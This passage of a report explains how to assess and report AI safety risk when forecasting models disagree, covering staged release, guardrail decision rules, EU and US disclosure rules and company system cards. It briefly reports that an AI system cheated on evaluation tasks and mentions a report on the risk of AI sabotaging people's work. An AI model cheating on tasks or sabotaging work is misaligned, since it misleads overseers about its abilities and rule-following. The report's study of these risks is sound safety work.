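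Murray and colleagues apply this reasoning to safety research, arguing that assessors should run the experiments with the greatest value of information, those that could change the estimated risk most. Their models can help by showing which input contributes most to the upper estimate of risk and where expert disagreement has the most influence.

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes a way to release a new type of system, such as a self-driving car, in stages. The developer limits early use to keep the chance of an accident acceptable, then uses the record of safe operation to justify expanding use. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version that ties each stage to a conservative estimate of the chance that the system will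 run without failure for a set period.

A simplified calculation with Strigini's airliner shows how the stages grow. Suppose the airline accepts at most a 1% chance of an accident in each stage. The first stage can have ten flights. After 100 flights without an accident, the next stage can have 29 flights. After 300, it can have about 46,000, because by then the airliner is very unlikely to be one of the bad types.

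### When a trial does not help

Staging does not make the first accident less likely if the airline keeps expanding until one happens. A bad airliner type will almost certainly crash within 10,000 flights, whether it makes them in stages or all at once. But staging lets the airline ground the type after one crash, when full release might have led to dozens before anyone reacted.

That benefit disappears if the first failure is an irreversible catastrophe. The 100-use trial is worthwhile when a failure costs $1,000, but it has a 58% chance of causing at least one failure. A trial of a system that could do irreversible harm is useful only if it produces warnings before that harm occurs. Strigini therefore asks for strictly monitored operation that is free of surprises as well as accidents.

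Rare harms cause a different problem, because a trial of any practical size will probably produce no failures whichever source is right. *Certified Control* (2021) cites an estimate that self-driving cars would need to cover 275 million miles to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is below the human rate of about one per 100 million miles. Waymo, a leading developer, had reported 20 million miles at the time. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), developers can resolve the uncertainty only by deploying the cars at scale, but the uncertainty is too great to justify deploying them. The paper proposes combining testing, rigorous engineering, feedback after release and a strong safety culture, so that the decision doesn't depend on mileage alone.

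Evidence from a trial may also go out of date. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models when companies should adopt AI if they cannot easily reverse the decision. It finds no general rule in favour of moving faster or waiting longer, and concludes that a pilot makes sense when it builds abilities that remain useful after the next generation of AI models arrives. The paper is about profits, but a similar condition applies to safety evidence. If a developer plans to replace a system in three months, a clean trial record is worth much less unless it also supports conclusions about the replacement.

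### Different rules with the same threshold

Sometimes the company has to decide even though no trial can settle the disagreement. Suppose it will release the system only if the estimated failure rate is at most 0.02. It might base that estimate on the average, on an upper percentile or on the worst source. The 95th percentile is the lowest rate for which at least 95% of the weight lies at or below it. The table shows how these estimates change as clean uses reduce the weight of the 0.10 source.

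| Clean uses | Average | 95th percentile | Worst source with at least 1% weight | Worst source of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.037 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.011 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 30 | 0.007 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

All four rules forbid release at the start. The rule based on the average permits it after 11 clean uses, the one based on the 95th percentile after 23, and the one based on the worst source with at least 1% of the weight after 39. The rule based on the worst source of all never permits it.

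Deciding by the average leads to the lowest expected loss if the weights are right, and it can still be cautious. A company that fears many failures at once can average the harm under each source, as in the k² example, and that average will already reflect the disagreement. The main objection is that averaging requires exact weights, which are often little more than guesses.

An upper percentile appeals to regulators because it limits the chance that the true risk is above the threshold. Murray and colleagues give an example of this kind of claim, that if a system has a certain test score, we can be 90% confident that expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion. But a percentile doesn't reflect how high the risk could be beyond it. In the airliner example, the 90th percentile is 1 in 10 million, while the average is 1 in 1,000. A percentile can therefore be far less cautious than the average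 when a small part of the weight is on a very high risk. With only a few sources, it can also jump from one source's figure to another's after a tiny change in the weights.

A worst-case rule doesn't require exact weights for the sources, and it keeps the true risk below the threshold as long as at least one source is right. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly for caution in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Because AI could cause extremely severe harm and the likelihood is unknown, they argue that the precautionary principle applies and that developers should evaluate such risks carefully before taking them.

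Critics object that a worst-case rule bases the decision on the most extreme source alone. If ten sources estimate the risk at 0.001 and an eleventh estimates it at 0.10, the rule uses 0.10. Consulting more sources can raise the estimate but never lower it. Someone who wants to stop a release therefore has a reason to submit an alarming forecast, and a developer who wants to go ahead has a reason not to ask for one. An upper figure such as Lohn's Plausibility faces a similar objection, because it can stay high simply because there is little evidence against a catastrophe.

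Withholding a system can also do harm. For an AI system that helps hospitals find security flaws, one plausible model may predict that releasing it will help attackers, and another may predict that delaying it will leave hospitals exposed. A worst-case rule that considers only the harm from release will always favour delay. To be fair to both options, the assessor has to compare the worst plausible result of each.

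### The most cautious theory that is still plausible

One response to the critics is to ignore extreme sources once the evidence makes them implausible. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) develop a mathematical version of this idea for a guardrail, a program that blocks an AI system's action if the chance of harm is too high. They imagine a committee in which one unknown member has the correct theory of the world. Averaging the members' forecasts goes wrong if the correct member is in the minority. Using the highest forecast always gives a safe upper limit, but that forecast may come from a member whose theory fits the evidence very badly.

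Their rule ranks the theories by posterior weight, from highest to lowest. It keeps a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. The guardrail then uses the highest chance of harm that any remaining theory gives. They prove that

if α < δ × (prior weight of the true theory), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds this figure

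The guarantee holds at every step, even if the data change over time. With α = 0.01, the rule matches the column for sources with at least 1% of the weight. Each source had a prior weight of 1/3, so if one of them is right, the chance that the limit ever fails is at most about 3%.

If none of the sources is right, the guarantee does not apply. A true failure rate of 0.20 would exceed the limit from the start. Including more theories makes it more likely that one is right, but each then gets less prior weight, so α has to be smaller. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 0.00005, so a theory can stay in the set with almost no support from the evidence.

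Bengio and colleagues tested the rule in a simulated game with 1,024 theories of this kind. In each of 10,000 rounds, an AI agent chose up to 25 times among ten actions with unknown average rewards. If a reward went above a certain level, an explosion ended the round. With a very small α, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a middling α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. With a large α, it usually underestimated the danger of the most dangerous actions. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the cautious rule is better than averaging, though when α was large, the limit held more often than the theorem guarantees.

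Explosions were common even with a comparison guardrail that knew the true theory, because it was used repeatedly and allowed any action with up to a 0.1 chance of an explosion. Bengio and colleagues point out that 25 actions with a 0.1 risk each together have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion. A risk limit for each action therefore has to account for how many actions there will be.

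Bengio's *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* lists excessive caution first among its open problems. Some simple theories may predict harm from harmless actions and still fit any amount of data. His *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds* suggests giving simpler theories more prior weight, which would make it harder for a contrived theory to determine the decision.

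The bound therefore resolves the critics' objection only where there is relevant evidence. The weight of the 0.10 source fell below 1% only after 39 clean uses. For a catastrophe that has never happened, the sources roughly keep their initial weights. An alarming source then determines the result if the assessor gave it a weight of 1%, but has no effect if the weight was 0.9%.

### Agreeing on safeguards without agreeing on the risk

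Jackson and colleagues suggest that whether models agree on which safeguards work best may matter more for decisions than how accurately they estimate damage. Models could plausibly agree on this because many safeguards reduce harm by a proportion. If one safeguard halves the chance that an attack succeeds and another cuts it by a tenth, the first prevents more harm whether attackers make 100 attempts or 100,000.

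The best evidence comes from epidemics. Shea, Borchering and colleagues (2023), in *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty*, asked 16 teams to forecast the effects of four policies for reopening workplaces in a US county of 100,000 people during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams' 17 models predicted very different numbers of infections, but in all of them immediate reopening led to the most infections. The models' rankings of the policies were also generally consistent for deaths and hospital admissions, which surprised the researchers because so little was known at the time about how well the policies would work.

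*Vote-processing rules for combining control recommendations from multiple models* reports similar results for Ebola and foot-and-mouth disease. But models can conflict, as some in the COVID-19 study did over how likely each policy was to cause a second outbreak. Models of AI risk may conflict more often if they disagree about where the harm comes from. For example, better email filters will rank highly in a model where most of the harm comes from phishing, but not in one where most of it comes from attacks on power stations.

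Even when models agree completely on a ranking, that may not be enough to settle the main decision. In the combined COVID-19 forecast, keeping workplaces closed and reopening them two weeks after the peak led to similar median peaks in hospital admissions. But the chance of needing more than the county's 200 beds was 11% with closure and 34% with reopening, which matters when deciding how many extra beds to prepare. Full closure was best for health, but the ranking reversed for the economic measure because full closure kept workplaces shut for 184 days, compared with a median of 96 days for reopening. To choose between them, officials had to know how much illness each extra day of closure would prevent.

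A company deciding whether to release an AI system faces the same kind of trade-off. Suppose its best safeguard would halve the damage from misuse and cost $10 million a year. If one model forecasts $10 million of damage a year without the safeguard and another forecasts $100 million, the safeguard would prevent $5 million or $50 million a year. It would be worth its cost only under the second forecast, even if both models rank it above every other safeguard.

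## How should model disagreement be reported in a safety assessment?

A safety assessment should list each source's estimate and its assumptions next to any average. Current rules for the most advanced AI systems don't require this. They require companies to assess catastrophic risks, and in Europe to explain some uncertainties, but a company can still sum up a risk in a single word such as "moderate". Companies' published assessments usually report test results as numbers but describe the risk itself in words.

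### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose AI systems. According to CSET, the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 July 2025 that sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* agree to model how each large-scale risk could arise and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. They can express the estimate as a "risk score, risk matrix, probability distribution" or in another adequate format. The chapter's examples include both the words "moderate" and "critical" and a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros.

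The chapter mentions uncertainty in several places:

| Part of the assessment | What the company must provide or consider |
|---|---|
| Forecast of when its systems will reach the next risk level | The forecast's "underlying assumptions and uncertainties" |
| Safety margin | "Potential limitations, changes, and uncertainties" in the sources of risk, the assessment and the safeguards |
| Report on each AI system | "Uncertainties and assumptions about how the model would be used" |
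| Case for release | The foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold |

A company has to explain its uncertainty about when a danger will arrive, but it may describe the danger in one word. The measures on modelling and estimating risk do not mention rival forecasting models. Competing views are most likely to appear in reports by outside evaluators, which the company must attach if they are available and not confidential. The company sends these documents to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

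California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), companies must publish a "transparency report" about each advanced system that includes assessments of catastrophic risk. The law's threshold for such a risk is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Large developers also send summaries of some assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

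Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act also requires summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can make further rules.

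Jackson and colleagues observe that the European and Californian rules leave the assessment method largely undefined. The EU chapter calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but researchers do not agree on what the state of the art is. A company with three forecasts a hundredfold apart could probably comply by reporting only one of them.

### What companies publish

A *system card* is a company's description of an AI system's abilities, tests and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies use system cards unevenly and that most do not list possible misuses systematically. Touzet and colleagues found that most public attempts to estimate AI risk measure what systems can do but do not estimate the likelihood or size of harm.

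Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 describes a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who had the system's help scored 63% on average, compared with 25% for those who had only the internet. Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that the system needed stricter safeguards, and applied them. OpenAI's 2025 card for ChatGPT agent classed the system's biological capability as "High" as a precaution, while acknowledging that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

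The third document is an Anthropic report on the risk that its systems might sabotage people's work. Anthropic judged the risk to be very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the risk level but not with all of the reasoning. None of the three documents states its conclusion as a probability or a range.

A precautionary label is a reasonable basis for choosing safeguards, but a label of "high" can mean either that the assessors are confident the system is dangerous or that they disagree and have chosen to be careful. Someone deciding whether to pay for more tests needs to know which, because tests are more useful in the second case.

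### Three time horizons for one system

METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives three estimates of the system's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. The estimates are 11.3 hours, about 71 hours and over 270 hours, depending on how METR scores attempts in which the system cheated. METR does not consider any of them robust.

The time horizon is lowest when cheating counts as failure and highest when it counts as success. The lowest figure is therefore the better guide to work the system completes within the rules, while the highest also reflects what it can achieve by breaking them.

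The average of the three is at least 117 hours, which none of the scoring methods produced. It would also hide three useful facts:

- The choice of scoring method changes the result by a factor of at least 24. At the fastest and slowest rates of progress in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, that is equivalent to about 13 months or two and a half years of progress.
- Cheating must have been common on the tasks that determine the estimate. If it had been rare, the scoring method would have made little difference.
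- More attempts at the same tasks would not settle which figure to use. METR could narrow the statistical uncertainty around each one, but the reader would still have to decide whether cheating should count.

The cheating is also a safety finding. A company that wants to give the system access to its computers may care more about how often the system breaks rules than about whether its time horizon is 11 hours or 71.

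### From a named hazard to a family of curves

In 1996, the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels of detail in a risk analysis, numbered 0 to 5. The table applies them to 100 uses of the system in the three-source example, where the estimated chance of failure per use is 0.001, 0.01 or 0.10, depending on the source.

| Level | What the analyst reports | In the example |
|---|---|---|
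| 0 | The hazard | The system can fail |
| 1 | The worst case | All 100 uses fail |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | A failure rate of 0.10, or about 10 failures |
| 3 | A best estimate | A failure rate of 0.01, or about 1 failure |
| 4 | One risk curve | A 0.58 chance of at least one failure and 0.18 of ten or more |
| 5 | A family of risk curves | One curve for each source, with a chance of ten or more failures of under 0.001, under 0.001 or 0.55 |

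A *risk curve* shows the probability of at least a given amount of harm, for each possible amount. At level 4, the analyst averages the sources into one curve. From that curve alone, the 0.18 chance of ten or more failures could mean that every source gives this outcome a fairly low probability. The separate curves at level 5 show that two sources give it a probability close to zero and one gives it a probability above one half.

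Paté-Cornell did not argue that every decision needs level 5. If a company can remove a hazard cheaply, it may be enough to know that the hazard exists. The extra detail is useful when safeguards are expensive and the choice depends on which source is right.

### Separate words for likelihood and confidence

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses one scale for how likely an outcome is and another for how sure its authors are. On the likelihood scale, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0–10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means 0–1%. Confidence runs from very low to very high and depends on how strong the evidence is and how well it agrees.

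The two scales could help readers of AI assessments distinguish a well-supported estimate of 4% from a guess of 4%. But the IPCC's likelihood scale is too coarse for rare failures. All three estimates in the example fall within "very unlikely", even though the highest is a hundred times the lowest. The confidence rating would be low because the sources disagree, but readers would not learn how far apart the estimates are.

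*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes bands that each cover about a factor of ten. Assessors choose one band for likelihood and another for severity, document their assumptions and collect the results in a risk report card. The three sources would fall into three different bands, so readers could see the disagreement without trusting exact figures. The UK's National Risk Register similarly charts threats by likelihood and impact.

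The International AI Safety Report describes disagreement in words. Its 2025 edition said that some experts considered it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some considered it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. The 2026 edition judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. The 2025 wording shows that experts disagree about future systems, but it doesn't give their probabilities, so "modest" could mean 1% to one reader and 20% to another.

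### How readers understand ranges and disagreement

David Budescu and colleagues tested the IPCC's likelihood terms on people in 24 countries. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, so they overestimated the probability meant by "very unlikely". They understood the terms better when the numerical range appeared beside each one.

Nathan Dieckmann and colleagues found that many people treat every value in a range as equally likely. Adding a best estimate, or a picture of the distribution, reduced this mistake. A safety assessment that reports an interval of 0.04–0.22 should therefore also give its central estimate of 0.10.

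Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, to test whether admitting uncertainty reduces readers' trust. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, while vague verbal statements reduced it more. The experiments concerned everyday facts such as unemployment figures, so assessors might get a different response to a disputed forecast of catastrophe.

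Readers may find open disagreement harder to accept than a range. Michael Smithson found that people prefer two sources who agree on a vague answer to two who give conflicting precise ones, even when the information is much the same, and that they tend to think less of sources who conflict. Merging the estimates into one range could avoid this reaction, but it would hide which assumptions matter. It is better to keep the estimates separate and explain briefly why they differ.

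Most of this research studied members of the public. Regulators and company executives have more practice with risk estimates, but they may have less time to read them.

### A report on the three sources

The table gives a possible model report for the three-source example. The descriptions of the sources and the 90% intervals are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What is the chance that one use causes a failure costing about $1,000, if a person supervises the system? |
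| Period | The first six months after release |
| Source A, statistics from tests | 0.001 (0.0003–0.003) |
| Source B, causal model | 0.01 (0.004–0.025) |
| Source C, expert panel | 0.10 (0.04–0.22) |
| Weights | One third each, because no relevant record exists and the sources use different evidence |
| Pooled estimates | Average 0.037; geometric mean of odds 0.010 |
| Shared assumptions | Supervision works as planned, the system does not change, and nobody finds a new way to attack it |
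| Results that would change the weights | After 100 uses, no failures would lower the average to 0.004, and five failures would raise it to 0.093 |

The report gives no single interval for the pooled estimate. Averaging the lower and upper ends of the three intervals separately would give 0.015–0.083, which contains none of the three sources' central estimates (0.001, 0.01 and 0.10). A reader who saw only that interval would think all three failure rates were unlikely.

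The next table shows how much the result depends on each source:

| Sources | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Without A | 0.055 | 0.032 |
| Without B | 0.051 | 0.010 |
| Without C | 0.0055 | 0.003 |

If the company will release the system only when the average is at most 0.02, the decision depends on Source C. The average stays above the limit without either one of the other sources, but falls to about a quarter of the limit without C. The company should therefore find out why the expert panel is so pessimistic before it spends money refining the other two estimates.

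The assessor should also commit in advance to how new results will change the weight given to each model. Otherwise, someone who dislikes a result can dismiss the test as irrelevant. The figures in the report come from Bayesian model averaging, so they apply only if the first 100 uses resemble later ones and failures are independent of one another.

Shared assumptions need their own entry because comparing the sources cannot test them. For example, all three estimates may be too low if supervision fails. Jackson and colleagues recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the assessor is in it, so that people know which parts to check when something changes. Participants in their workshop generally wanted updates after important changes, such as a much more capable system or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. Under the EU chapter, a company has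 to update its report when its case for release has weakened and, in most cases, at least every six months for its most capable systems.

### Objections to detailed reporting

The first objection is that these figures give a false sense of precision. An expert who can barely tell 1% from 5% gains no knowledge by writing 0.037. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed risk models can have the same effect when their inputs are poor. This is a good reason to round the figures, or to use bands like those proposed by Wisakanto and colleagues. It is a weaker reason to report only a word such as "moderate", which would hide the disagreement. Readers who see three estimates a hundredfold apart can tell that nobody knows the answer precisely.

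Choosing sources selectively is a more serious problem. Suppose a developer adds four near-copies of Source A and weights all seven sources equally. The average falls from 0.037 to 0.016, which is under the release limit. Leaving out one source at a time would not show that the decision depends on the copies, because removing any one of them raises the average only to 0.019, still under the limit. The assessor has to leave out Source A and all its copies together, which raises the average to 0.055, over the limit.

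A developer could also leave an alarming forecast out of the report. To prevent this, it could name its sources before seeing their results and publish all the results, including any it later rejected. Outside evaluators would need the freedom to add their own sources. Jackson and colleagues suggest that companies build the basic risk models and that outside evaluators check, challenge or extend them with independent information. They add that an organisation should not audit a company it also provides services to.

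Detailed reports could also help attackers, for example by revealing which step of an attack AI makes much easier. Workshop participants proposed sharing general findings widely and keeping sensitive details for trusted technical bodies. They thought the structure of a model would often be more useful to share than its exact inputs, which may be more sensitive. New York's law lets developers remove information from public reports to protect public safety or trade secrets, as long as they justify the removal and keep records.

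The need for secrecy does not justify hiding all disagreement. The table for the three-source example includes no instructions for causing a failure. A company could publish the estimates, the weights and the results with each source left out in turn, and give the details of how an attack might work only to the regulator.

Companies may also withhold alarming forecasts because they fear lawsuits or damage to their reputation. Participants suggested legal protection for companies that disclose a risk in good faith before they have a safeguard for it. This might lead to more honest reports, but the protection would need limits so that a company could not escape responsibility for a danger simply by disclosing it.

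The last objection is that decision-makers will not read all this, since a minister choosing between several policies cannot study every source behind every estimate. An independent body could compare and summarise the models, as the IPCC does for climate science. Jackson and colleagues note that governments have put pressure on the IPCC because it works by consensus, and that its reports have historically understated the pace of climate change relative to the upper range of model projections. AI companies and governments might press a similar body to choose reassuring estimates.

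A short summary can still report the disagreement. For the three-source example, two sentences would be enough: "The average estimate is that about 4 in 100 uses will fail, but the sources' estimates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. The system meets the release limit only if we leave out the expert panel." The tables can follow for anyone who wants to check the weights or question the decision.
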